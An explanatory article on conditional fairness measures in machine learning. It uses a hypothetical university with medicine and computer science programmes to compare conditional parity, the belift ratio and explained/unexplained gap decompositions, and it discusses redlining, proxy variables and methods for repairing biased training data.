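# Conditional fairness measures and variables correlated with the protected attribute: programme choice in university admissions

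## What conditional fairness measures do

Fairness measures are statistics for judging whether a decision procedure treats groups differently. The procedure may be an admissions committee, a bank's lending rules or a computer model trained on past decisions. The simplest measures compare how often each group gets the good outcome. Conditional fairness measures make the same comparison among people who are alike in another respect, such as their education or the university programme they applied to, so that a difference in that respect is not mistaken for discrimination.

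The difficulty with conditional fairness measures is choosing which variables to hold fixed. Some variables, such as programme choice, already differ between the groups, and researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison should condition on them.

### An invented university

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a hypothetical university with two programmes, medicine and computer science. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. Most of the women choose medicine, most of the men choose computer science, and medicine is harder to get into.

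| Programme and sex | Applied | Got in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, women | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Medicine, men | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Computer science, women | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Computer science, men | 800 | 320 | 40% |

Within each programme, women and men have the same chance of admission. But overall, the university accepts 240 of the 1,000 women (24%) and 360 of the 1,000 men (36%).

Sex is the protected attribute here: a characteristic that may not count against anyone. Write P(+|m) for the probability that a man gets in and P(+|f) for the probability that a woman does. The overall gap is the difference between them before one takes anything else into account:

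P(+|m) − P(+|f) = 36% − 24% = 12 percentage points.

A second test compares women and men within each programme. Programme serves in it as a legitimate variable, meaning a non-protected feature that one accepts as a good reason for different outcomes. If e stands for a value of that variable (medicine, say), conditional parity requires

P(+|e,m) = P(+|e,f) for every value e.

The invented university passes this test but fails a test of equal overall rates. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give a more general definition that also covers outcomes such as salaries. They point out that a woman at a consulting firm who compares her pay only with that of men in her own position implicitly allows the firm to pay other positions differently. Conditioning on a variable always allows outcomes to differ between the values of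 that variable.

The requirement is also strict because parity has to hold at every value. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a small hiring example in which the model selects women and men with long experience and more education at the same rate. Among less experienced applicants, it selects all of the men and half of the women, and this disparity alone means that the model fails the test.

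### Why totals and parts disagree

Each group's overall rate is an average of the programme rates, weighted by where that group applies:

- women: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%
- men: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%

The programme rates are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. Men are 60 percentage points more likely than women to choose computer science, and its acceptance rate is 20 points higher than medicine's. Multiplying the two differences (0.60 × 20) gives the 12-point gap. The gap would be zero if women and men applied to the programmes in the same proportions, or if both programmes had the same acceptance rate.

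Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds inside every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined figures. In the table above, a gap in the total disappears within the subgroups. A small further change can produce a full reversal. Žliobaitė and colleagues also simulated a biased version of their university. Applicants' test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100, and the pass mark is 70. Applicants to computer science gain ten points and applicants to medicine lose ten. The bias then adds five points for each man and subtracts five for each woman. To enter medicine, a woman therefore needs a raw score above 85 and a man needs one above 75, so 15% of women and 25% of men are admitted. In computer science, 35% of women and 45% of men are admitted.

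Now let 800 of every 1,000 women choose computer science and 800 of every 1,000 men choose medicine. The overall rate comes to 31% for women and 29% for men. Women lead by two points in the total, although each programme accepts them at a rate ten points lower than men. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the university slightly favours women. (The best-known real case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where, as Ritov and colleagues recount, men's lead in the total became a small lead for women after adjustment for department.)

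Neither equal overall rates nor conditional parity implies the other, and the two can conflict. Suppose the first, unbiased university had to accept 30% of each sex while keeping its programmes' acceptance rates 20 points apart. It could do this by accepting 26% of women and 14% of men in medicine, and 46% of women and 34% of men in computer science. This would replace the 12-point overall gap in favour of men with a 12-point gap in favour of women within each programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination. They found that existing methods for cleaning up training data, which aimed at equal overall rates, produced it on real income data.

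### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and redlining

Nothing in the first table suggests that anyone looked at an applicant's sex, which rules out direct discrimination but not indirect discrimination. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), which governs equal treatment of women and men in employment and vocational training, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary.

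*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives examples of direct and indirect discrimination. A landlord who turns away a tenant for belonging to a minority discriminates directly. A club that accepts only a driving licence as identification may discriminate indirectly against people with impaired sight, who cannot get one. At the invented university, separate pass marks for women and men would be direct discrimination. The stricter standard in medicine is neutral on its face but mainly affects women, so by analogy with the directive, whether it is indirect discrimination depends on the "unless" clause.

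Much of the history of suspicion towards neutral criteria comes from American housing. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) defines redlining as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for a loan. Mortgage lenders once did this widely in inner-city neighbourhoods, especially Black ones. The Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insured mortgages, began doing it in 1934. Its staff had concluded that no loan could be sound if Black people lived in the neighbourhood or might move there. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining.

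A bank can redline a neighbourhood without recording anyone's race. Žliobaitė points out that two residents of the same neighbourhood get the same answer whatever their race, and that the harm comes from the artificially low approval rate for the whole neighbourhood.

The invented university's numbers also fit a lending example, with neighbourhoods in place of programmes. Suppose 800 Black and 200 white people apply for loans from one neighbourhood, and 200 Black and 800 white people apply from another. The bank accepts 20% of applicants from the first and 40% from the second. Conditional parity given neighbourhood holds exactly, and the overall gap is again 12 percentage points. If the bank set the lower rate because of the race of the people who live there, it clearly discriminated, yet it still satisfies conditional parity. Ritov and colleagues warn that enforcing conditional parity is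 "vacuous" when the conditioning variables include a stand-in for race such as a zip code.

Fairness therefore requires more than equal treatment within each programme or neighbourhood. The difference between the programmes must also be justified, and both Žliobaitė and colleagues and Žliobaitė's later survey include this as a second condition. In the invented university, each programme receives 1,000 applications, and medicine accepts 200 people while computer science accepts 400. The example assumes that this is because medicine is more competitive, but the table would look the same if somebody had kept medicine small because women apply to it.

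### One correlation, several possible causes

The terms "mediator" and "proxy" help to distinguish these cases. A mediator is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision. In the invented university, programme choice is a mediator because sex affects which programme people choose and the programme affects their chance of acceptance. A proxy stands in for the protected attribute because it reveals who belongs to which group. Neighbourhood was a proxy for race wherever lenders avoided an area because of who lived there.

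A single variable can be both correlated with the protected attribute and relevant to the decision. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that postcodes carry information about race and also about local property prices, which bear on whether a loan is sound. Their simulations show how programme choice can also be both.

In one run, the two programmes have identical standards and the only unfairness is a five-point bonus for men and a five-point penalty for women. Each programme then accepts 25% of women and 35% of men. If 80% of women and 20% of men choose medicine, the combined acceptance rate is 27% for medicine and 33% for computer science. This six-point gap comes entirely from the different proportions of men and women applying to each programme. The researchers also trained a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through simple questions) on test scores and programme, with sex deleted from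 the data. The tree still reproduced the discrimination through programme. The effect was strong when sex and programme were closely related and absent when they were independent.

With the real difference in standards restored, medicine accepts 17% of its applicants and computer science 43%. Of that 26-point gap, 20 points reflect the programmes' standards and six reflect bias against women, who apply disproportionately to medicine. Someone who knew only each applicant's programme and outcome could not separate the two components. Knowing each applicant's sex makes this possible here, but only because the standards themselves are assumed to be fair.

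American lending law is disputed on whether a proxy has to be deliberate. The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact, which covers policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator dropped disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in April 2026. The advocacy group NCLC quotes the new official commentary, under which neutral criteria remain unlawful only as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group. On that reading, the Act still bars lenders from using postcodes to disguise a racial preference, but it no longer covers a postcode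 rule that unintentionally harms Black applicants. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) adds that liability for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act is unaffected. Two organisations challenged the regulator's rule in federal court in October.

### Measures that condition on programme and measures that do not

Žliobaitė separates absolute measures from conditional ones. The overall gap is an absolute measure, so all 12 points count as discrimination, whatever the reason for them. Conditional measures are meant to exclude the part of the gap that legitimate differences between people explain, but they differ in which variables can count as legitimate explanations.

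Under conditional parity, programme choice may explain a difference in admission rates even though it correlates with sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues go further and require such a correlation, defining an explanatory attribute as one that is related to the protected attribute and also carries objective information about the outcome. They need the correlation because a variable that women and men share in equal proportions gives both groups the same weights, and so by itself explains none of the gap between them. When they tested race as an explanation for the income gap between women and men in American census data, it explained essentially nothing, because race and sex are independent. Working hours explained some of the gap, and women in the data worked fewer hours.

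The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the variable is acceptable. In the same data, "relationship" explained much of the income difference, but its values include "husband" and "wife", which are little more than other words for a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues say that there is no objective truth about which attributes are acceptable, and they leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a decision maker who makes this choice could game the test by picking convenient variables.

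Other conditional measures exclude every variable that correlates with the protected attribute, so they don't rely on anyone's choice of variables. They treat the excluded variables as redlining attributes, meaning non-protected features that are suspect because of the correlation alone. The belift ratio is one such measure. It offers protection in the neighbourhood case, where a bank could otherwise use neighbourhood to explain away its lending pattern. In the university case, however, it also rules out programme choice as an explanation. Žliobaitė writes that if women are more likely to apply to the more competitive programme, "the programmes cannot have different acceptance rates" without the whole difference counting as discrimination. The invented university could satisfy such a measure by accepting 30% of applicants to each programme, which would require adding 100 places in medicine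 and cutting 100 in computer science. This would not make its treatment of women and men within each programme any more equal.

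## The belift ratio and why it cannot credit programme choice

The belift ratio developed from an older measure called elift (extended lift), which Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini proposed in 2008 for finding discrimination in records of past decisions. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, they illustrate elift with an example in which 25% of all New Yorkers have a bad credit rating, against 75% of Black New Yorkers, so the elift is 75 / 25 = 3.

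Write C for the decision, A for membership of the protected group and B for the context, which here is living in New York. Then

elift = P(C | A, B) / P(C | B).

The result depends heavily on the context. If the context is applying to medicine at the invented university, the elift for women's admission is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, and for computer science it is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1. Elift then agrees with conditional parity and, like conditional parity, misses redlining if the context is the neighbourhood.

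Ruggieri and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the neighbourhood with the whole city. Suppose that 95% of people in one zip code have a bad rating, and that census data show 80% of the residents are Black. Even if the 5% without a bad rating are all Black, 75 of every 80 Black residents still have one. That is about 94%, or roughly 3.7 times the city's 25%.

Mancuhan and Clifton (2014), in *Combating discrimination using Bayesian networks*, build a similar comparison into the measure itself. Their belift ratio (Bayesian elift) removes from the denominator any variable closely tied to the protected attribute, so residents of a redlined neighbourhood are no longer compared only with each other. The same rule removes programme choice, because it is also correlated with the protected attribute.

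### How the method works

A Bayesian network is a graph of the attributes in a dataset, with arrows between attributes that depend directly on each other. If an arrow runs from sex to occupation, sex is the parent and occupation is the child. Each attribute has a table with the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the entries from these tables gives the probability of any complete record, from which we can calculate a person's chance of a particular decision. *A Model of Selective Advantage for the Efficient Inference of Cancer Clonal Evolution* (2016) points out, in a passage on Mancuhan and Clifton's method, that an arrow need not mean that one attribute causes the other.

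The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a network from past decisions, with the protected attribute included. Mancuhan and Clifton start from a network in which every attribute depends only on the decision, and a search algorithm then adds arrows between attributes.
2. Make a copy of the network.
3. Delete the protected attribute from the copy, along with its parents and children. The decision itself stays, even if it is one of the parents. The deleted neighbours are the redlining attributes.
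4. For each person, calculate the chance of the decision from the original network and from the copy, and divide the first by the second.

With a for the protected attributes, r for the redlining attributes and b for everything that remains, the ratio is

belift = P(C | a, r, b) / P(C | b).

Mancuhan and Clifton add a condition about decision flips. The two probabilities must lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary t, which they set at 0.5:

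P(C | a, r, b) > t > P(C | b).

If C is a low income, for instance, then however large the ratio is, the procedure counts a woman as discriminated against only if her probability of a low income is above 50% in the original network and below 50% in the copy.

A person who meets this condition counts as discriminated against if the ratio also exceeds a threshold. Mancuhan and Clifton set the threshold at 1, which they call the "perfect equality point", because European and American law requires equal treatment. They allow a higher threshold where the legal setting calls for one. A threshold of 1 excludes no one who meets the flip condition, because the ratio always exceeds 1 when its numerator is above t and its denominator is below t.

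They demonstrate the procedure on ten hypothetical car insurance customers. The records give each driver's accident history, type of car, occupation and gender, and whether the monthly premium is at least 100. The network links gender to occupation, so the copy leaves out both and keeps accident history and type of car. The procedure picks out two drivers, both women in administrative jobs who have had no accidents and pay 100 or more. All the vets and administrators in these records are women, and all the doctors and engineers are men. The data therefore cannot show whether the insurer charged these two more for being women or for being administrators, and either counts as discrimination under the belift ratio.

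### The ratio at the invented university

At the university where each programme treats women and men alike, sex and programme are strongly related, so the copy excludes both. No other attribute remains, so the baseline is the overall acceptance rate, 600 out of 2,000 applicants, or 30%.

| Programme and sex | Chance given sex and programme | Baseline | Belift for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, women | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
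| Medicine, men | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Computer science, women | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |
| Computer science, men | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |

A man and a woman who apply to medicine get the same ratio, because the ratio here reflects the difference between the programmes. The sexes differ only in their average ratios, because more women than men are in the 0.67 rows. The average is 0.8 for women and 1.2 for men, which are their overall rates, 24% and 36%, divided by 30%.

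No adjustment of the programmes' acceptance rates can fix this while those rates differ. Suppose medicine accepts a share p of its applicants and computer science a share q, with each share the same for both sexes. The baseline is a weighted average of p and q. For every ratio to equal 1, both p and q must equal the baseline, which requires p = q. Žliobaitė's objection to belift rests on this arithmetic. She finds the same limitation in a simplified version that treats all attributes as redlining attributes.

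The objection applies more directly to the ratio than to the full procedure. The figures for rejection are 80% in medicine and 60% in computer science, both against a baseline of 70%. All are above 50%, so no decision changes and the full procedure finds no discrimination.

But that result depends on the acceptance rates. Suppose medicine accepted 40% of each sex and computer science 70%. The baseline admission rate would be 55%. An applicant to medicine would have a 60% chance of rejection against a baseline of 45%, which crosses the boundary and gives a ratio of 1.33. The procedure would now count the 480 women rejected from medicine as victims of discrimination, although the men who applied there faced the same odds.

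### Why independent variables explain nothing

Žliobaitė's survey gives a general formula for the explained part of an overall gap:

explained part = Σ (P(z|m) − P(z|f)) × P\*(+|z).

The sum runs over every value z of the legitimate variable. P(z|m) is the share of men with that value and P(z|f) is the share of women. P\*(+|z) is the acceptance rate that people with value z would have under equal treatment. If past decisions were biased, someone has to estimate that rate, but at the invented university it is the actual rate. The sum there is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12, which is the whole gap.

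Suppose z is independent of sex. Then P(z|m) = P(z|f) for every value of z, so each bracket is zero and the sum is zero whatever the acceptance rates are. A test score with the same distribution for women and men could decide almost every application and still explain none of the gap. A measure that admits only variables independent of sex therefore cannot explain any part of a gap.

The same thing happens in the belift ratio. If the attributes in the baseline are independent of sex, the average baseline is the same for women and men. At the invented university it is 30% for both. The numerators average 24% for women and 36% for men, so the entire gap comes from the attributes that the procedure deleted.

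The proof requires the permitted variables to be jointly independent of sex, not just individually. For example, half of each sex might apply to medicine and half of each sex might apply early, but with all the women who choose medicine applying early and all the men who choose it applying late. Neither variable alone predicts an applicant's sex, but together they determine it among applicants to medicine. If early and late applicants to medicine had different acceptance rates, the combination could explain part of a gap.

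Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) take the opposite approach to correlated variables. In *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, they treat department choice as a "fair variable" and condition on it.

### Correlated variables that survive the deletion

The belift procedure is less strict in practice than in the proof. It deletes only the protected attribute's neighbours in the network, and a variable can be correlated with sex without being one of those neighbours.

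Suppose that the university also recorded applicants' school subjects, and that sex affected programme choice only through those subjects. A network could then link sex to school subjects and school subjects to programme, with no arrow between sex and programme. The procedure would delete school subjects and keep programme. The baseline for medicine would become 20%, and the ratio for everyone who applied there would be 0.20 / 0.20 = 1. Whether the ratio treats programme choice as an excuse for the gap would therefore depend on whether the university had recorded school subjects, which has no bearing on whether programme choice is a good excuse.

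Similarly, in their analysis of American census data, Mancuhan and Clifton list relationship, occupation and marital status as redlining attributes. They do not list weekly working hours, although women in these data worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, according to Žliobaitė and colleagues. Working hours therefore stayed in the baseline, where they could account for some of the difference in income.

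Žliobaitė points out that people who make different assumptions about how the attributes interact can build different networks from the same data, and so get different discrimination scores. Changing the network can also change which attributes count as redlining, and therefore what the ratio measures as discrimination.

### Why Mancuhan and Clifton designed it this way

Mancuhan and Clifton want to detect indirect as well as direct discrimination. They delete the neighbours because these correlate most strongly with the protected attribute and could let it influence decisions that don't use it directly. Their main example is American redlining.

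Mancuhan and Clifton are also cautious about the law. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not set premiums by sex, even when actuarial evidence supports it. They therefore reject methods that need to know a person's sex to make a fair decision. Their method uses the protected attribute to examine past decisions, then removes it from the model that makes new ones.

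After finding the people who suffered discrimination, the method changes their recorded outcomes to the ones the baseline predicts. It deletes the protected attribute from the original network and updates the probability tables to fit the corrected records. But it keeps the redlining attributes, because they can be good predictors and the law does not ban their legitimate use. In the insurance example, the two women's premiums change to less than 100 and occupation remains in the final model. Similarly, a university's final model could still use programme choice to predict future admissions, even though programme choice could not justify past ones.

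Mancuhan and Clifton suggest that laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act might require an approach like theirs. They quote official commentary under which a lending practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it "meets a legitimate business need" that less harmful means could not serve as well. The regulator's April 2026 rule weakens this argument for American lending. The argument is also incomplete, because both the commentary and the European definition of indirect discrimination make an exception for justified practices, and the belift calculation does not apply that exception.

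Mancuhan and Clifton knew about this. Their stated aim was to find "the total discrimination", and they describe separating out its explainable part, as Žliobaitė and colleagues had proposed, as "a future extension". It is still a large omission, because they also criticise earlier methods for not distinguishing discriminatory practices from legitimate business reasons for an imbalance. Three years later, in the lecture slides *Dealing with Discriminatory Data Mining*, Clifton (2017) still sorted attributes into protected ones, those highly correlated with them, and those that are "okay to use". Programme choice at the invented university arguably belongs in both of the last two.

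### Experiments on credit and income data

Mancuhan and Clifton tested the procedure on two public datasets, looking for discrimination against women. The German Credit data record whether borrowers turned out to be good or bad risks, and the US Census Income data record whether people earned more than $50,000.

| | German Credit | US Census Income |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 16,281 |
| Redlining attributes | number of dependents | relationship, occupation, marital status |
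| Cases of discrimination found | 10 (1%) | 688 (4%) |
| Median belift | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Lowest and highest belift | 1.02 and 2.76 | 1.03 and 20.2 |

They used the German data as a control. Credit risk in these data reflects actual repayment, and the records cover only people who had already received a loan, so they expected to find little discrimination. They expected to find discrimination in the income data, and the results fit both expectations.

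The evidence is weaker than the contrast between 1% and 4% suggests. Mancuhan and Clifton dismiss the ten German cases as insignificant because they are very close to the decision boundary. But for a case that crosses the 50% boundary, a ratio of 1.65 means the two probabilities differ by at least 19 percentage points. Many of the census cases are closer to the boundary. Their lower-quartile ratio equals the minimum, 1.03, so for about a quarter of the 688 people the chance of a low income rose by less than two points, from just under 50% to just over it. At the other extreme, a ratio of 20.2 means the baseline put someone's chance of a low income below 5% and the full network put it above 50%.

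The control was also an easy one, because the only redlining attribute in the German data was the number of dependents. We can therefore learn little from the result about cases where a strongly correlated variable has a large and legitimate effect on the outcome. The invented university is such a case, and neither dataset includes one where the right answer is known.

Occupation makes the census result hard to interpret. If some women earned less because they worked in lower-paid occupations, the ratio includes that difference along with any unequal pay for the same work. Some people would call both discrimination. The figure of 688 doesn't show how much each contributes.

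Mancuhan and Clifton then used the census data to train a model on corrected records. Its predictions contained about 75% fewer cases of discrimination than those of an uncorrected model, while average accuracy fell only from 0.836 to 0.830. They point out some of the lost accuracy may be a good sign, because the test data contain past discrimination and a fairer model should not reproduce it. However, they counted the remaining cases with the belift procedure itself. If occupation is a legitimate reason for some differences in income, part of the 75% reduction came from removing justified differences.

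Mancuhan and Clifton also compared their model with six versions of a method that Calders and Verwer published in 2010. When the models could not use sex to make predictions, the older ones had discrimination scores between 0.047 and 0.286, and the new one scored 0.013. They conclude that even the best of the older models had three to four times as much discrimination as theirs. But they acknowledge that the scores measure different things. Their score is the share of people whom the belift procedure counts as discriminated against, while Calders and Verwer's reflects the disparity in outcomes between women and men. A model could do well on the belift score and still predict high incomes for far more men than women.

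## Splitting the gap into explained and unexplained parts

The belift ratio leaves programme choice out of its baseline. Žliobaitė and colleagues include it, and divide the overall gap into the part that programme choice explains and an unexplained remainder. Programme choice explains the whole gap at the first invented university, but only part of it in their second example.

### A university that favours men

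The same people apply as before, but the programmes now accept them at the rates from the biased simulation.

| Programme and sex | Applied | Got in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, women | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Medicine, men | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Computer science, women | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Computer science, men | 800 | 360 | 45% |

In total, 190 women (19%) and 410 men (41%) get in, a gap of 22 points. Some of that gap would exist without any bias, because most women apply to the programme that rejects more people. To find out how much, we need the rate at which each programme would have accepted people if it had treated the sexes equally. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint between the women's rate and the men's rate, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, 24% of women and 36% of men would get in, so programme choice explains 12 points of the gap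 and the other 10 are unexplained.

In symbols, the reference rate for programme z is

P\*(+|z) = [P(+|z,m) + P(+|z,f)] / 2,

and the unexplained part is the overall gap minus the sum given earlier for the explained part: 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10.

When the reference rate is the midpoint, a little algebra turns the unexplained part into

Σ ½ (P(z|m) + P(z|f)) × (P(+|z,m) − P(+|z,f)).

The unexplained part is a weighted average of the gaps inside the programmes. Each programme's weight is the mean of its share of the men and its share of the women. The gap is 10 points in favour of men in both programmes, so the average is also 10 points.

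The unexplained part is an average across programmes, so opposite gaps can cancel out. If medicine favoured men by 10 points and computer science favoured women by 10, the unexplained part would be zero, even though both programmes discriminate and conditional parity fails. Anyone who uses the unexplained part should therefore also check the gap in each programme.

### Which reference rate to use

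Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint because they assume that real bias works as it does in their simulation, which adds a fixed bonus to men's objective scores and subtracts an equal penalty from women's. This changes the outcome only for people near the pass mark. If women and men in a programme are equally capable, the share of men whom the bonus lifts over the mark roughly equals the share of women whom the penalty pushes below it, so the unbiased rate lies halfway between the two observed rates.

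In the simulations, the midpoint between men's and women's admission rates is exactly the unbiased rate, because test scores are spread evenly. With bell-shaped scores, it is slightly off. If the unbiased rate is 20%, and the men's bonus and women's penalty are each a fifth of a standard deviation, about 26% of men and 15% of women get in, and the midpoint is 20.5%. The midpoint is less accurate if the bias isn't symmetrical. If the university only penalised women, the men's rates would be the unbiased ones, and if it only gave men a bonus, the women's rates would be.

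The table compares four choices of reference rate for the biased university. The pooled rate is the share of a programme's applicants, women and men together, who got in.

| Reference rate | Medicine | Computer science | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 25% | 45% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Women's | 15% | 35% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Midpoint | 20% | 40% | 12 points | 10 points |
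| Pooled | 17% | 43% | 15.6 points | 6.4 points |

The first three agree only because both programmes favour men by the same amount. If medicine stays as it is but computer science accepts 40% of each sex, the overall gap is 17 points. The unexplained part is then 8 points at the men's rates, 2 points at the women's rates and 5 at the midpoint. At the men's rates, 80 more of the 1,000 women would have got in, all of them in medicine. At the women's rates, 20 of the 1,000 men would have lost their places. The same bias gives a much smaller figure at the women's rates because few men apply to medicine.

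Pooling causes a different problem, because the bias makes the programme that most women prefer look more selective than it is. In the simulation, this accounts for six of the 26 points between the programmes' pooled admission rates. Multiplying the 26 points by the 60-point difference in where women and men apply gives an explained part of 15.6 points. This includes 3.6 of the 10 points of bias, which are wrongly attributed to a difference in selectivity.

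Economists have had the same problem with wage gaps. Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, show that a common pooling method systematically overstates how much observable characteristics contribute to a gap. As a single measure of the unexplained gap, they favour the coefficient on group membership in a regression that also includes the other characteristics. At the biased university that coefficient is 10 points.

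There is still a case for the pooled rates. If medicine has exactly 170 places, equal treatment would admit 17% of each sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that fixing the number of places may be more reasonable for universities, where applications arrive in a batch. The midpoint assumes a fixed pass mark, which suits loans and salaries better, since people come one at a time and everyone who qualifies can succeed. Their university example therefore fits this assumption rather poorly. The right rate for medicine is 17% if it only had room for 170 people, and 20% if it would have taken 200 without the bias. The admissions table doesn't show which was the case.

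In a footnote to a later chapter, *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013) say that the average used in the method needs to be weighted by the proportion of applicants to each programme. This makes no difference in their example, because the programmes are equally popular. Weighting by the numbers of women and men within each programme would instead reproduce the pooled rates.

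### An older method from demography and economics

This way of splitting a gap is much older than research on fair algorithms. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published it in 1955 to separate differences in rates, such as death rates, from differences in the age, sex and race of two populations. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published regression versions for wage gaps in 1973. Many people now call it the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, though Žliobaitė and colleagues cite none of the three.

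Oaxaca has reservations about the joint name. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that the two methods coincide only when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Admission by programme meets the first two conditions, and using a linear regression meets the third. Kitagawa's formula also takes the simple average of the two groups' rates as its reference, so it gives the same 12 and 10 points.

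Žliobaitė and colleagues call the unexplained part "bad discrimination", whereas the older economics literature usually uses the more cautious label "unexplained". *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, points out that this part also includes the effect of unobserved factors. If the women who apply to medicine have better grades than the men who do, 10 points understates the bias, and if they have worse grades, it overstates it. Calling the unexplained part "bad discrimination" is only safe if women and men within each programme are equally qualified. The invented university was set up that way, but at a real one somebody would have to check.

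### What a model learns when sex is hidden

The decision tree that reproduced discrimination without using anyone's sex as an input was part of a larger experiment. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and varied the share of women choosing medicine from none to all while the share of men went from all to none. They trained trees on past decisions from three scenarios. In the first, the programmes have different standards and there is no bias. In the second, the standards are the same but decisions are biased. The third, like the biased university, has both different standards and bias.

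The table shows the gaps that their settings imply for a tree that predicts the more common outcome among applicants with the same programme and score, when 80% of women and 20% of men choose medicine. Each cell gives the overall gap, then the unexplained part, in points.

| Scenario | Past decisions | Tree without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Different standards, no bias | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 |
| Same standards, bias | 10 and 10 | 6 and 6 |
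| Different standards, bias | 22 and 10 | 18 and 6 |

In the first row, the tree accepts far more men than women but has learned nothing unfair, and the measure correctly shows no unexplained gap.

The problem in the third row comes from applicants whose scores lie between the women's pass mark and the men's. In medicine, these are scores from 76 to 85, which were enough for men but not for women. The tree does not have gender as an input, and since 80% of these applicants are women, it learns to reject all of them. In computer science, most applicants in the corresponding band are men, so it learns to accept all of them. Everyone who applies to medicine now faces the old standard for women, and everyone who applies to computer science faces the old standard for men, so the tree accepts 15% of applicants to medicine and 45% of applicants to computer science.

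This is the redlining effect. The tree satisfies conditional parity because it treats women and men within each programme identically. The six unexplained points appear only because Žliobaitė and colleagues keep the reference rates of 20% and 40% that they estimated from the past decisions. If the tree's own rates were the reference, the whole 18-point gap would count as explained. For a trained model, their condition that differences between programmes be justified therefore means that the model's programme rates must match the reference rates.

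People can produce the same effect on purpose. Kamiran and Žliobaitė imagine an admissions committee that no longer sees applicants' sex but knows that women prefer medicine. Each of the two programmes has 100 applicants, and there are 60 places in total. If the committee cuts medicine's acceptance rate to 10% and raises the other programme's to 50%, it admits 18% of women and 42% of men. This 24-point gap is twice what the reference rates would explain.

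### Two ways to repair the training data

Žliobaitė and colleagues correct the past decisions before training so that the model doesn't learn the bias. They considered training a separate model for each programme, but each model would have less data, and the decisions would still need correcting.

Their first method, local massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes:

1. Divide the records by the legitimate variable, so that each programme has its own group.
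2. In each group, train a model that estimates everyone's chance of acceptance, and use it to rank the women and the men separately.
3. For each sex, multiply the number of applicants by the distance between their actual rate and the reference rate. This is the number of outcomes to change.
4. Change the outcomes of the people closest to the borderline, from rejection to acceptance for women and from acceptance to rejection for men.

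At the biased university, the women's acceptance rate in medicine is 5 percentage points too low. The method therefore changes 40 of the 800 women's records from rejected to accepted, choosing the rejected women who came closest to getting in. It also changes 10 men in medicine from accepted to rejected. In computer science, it changes 10 women to accepted and 40 men to rejected. These changes affect 100 of the 2,000 records and make the data identical to those of the unbiased university. An earlier version, global massaging, ignores programmes and equalises the overall acceptance rates. With the same 600 places, it would have to change 110 women to accepted and 110 men to rejected.

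The method selects borderline cases because the bias model treats discrimination as a bonus of a few points, which makes no difference to applicants with very high or very low scores. The victims are therefore probably close to the pass mark. The method selects plausible victims but can't identify the actual ones, so it is adequate for training a model but would be a poor basis for compensating anybody.

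The second method, local preferential sampling, leaves each outcome alone and changes who is in the data. It deletes rejected women who were close to acceptance and duplicates accepted women who were close to rejection, and does the reverse for men. Moving the women in medicine from 15% to 20% takes 40 deletions and 40 duplications. (The published pseudocode halves both numbers, which would only get the rate to 17.5%.)

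### Results on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both methods on two real datasets. They used 15,696 people's records from Adult, the American census data mentioned earlier, to predict high or low income. They used 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census to predict whether someone worked in a high-income or a low-income profession. They treated each of the other attributes in turn as the legitimate variable.

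A tree trained without the sex attribute still had an unexplained gap, most clearly on the Adult data. The global methods caused the reverse discrimination mentioned earlier. On the Adult data, they left men at a disadvantage when one controlled for marital status, and at a smaller disadvantage when one controlled for working hours or age. The same happened on the Dutch data when one controlled for education.

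On the Adult data, the local methods brought the unexplained part close to zero for nearly every choice of legitimate variable. The exception was massaging with "relationship". Accuracy fell by at most 5%. Some loss is unavoidable because the test data presumably contain past bias.

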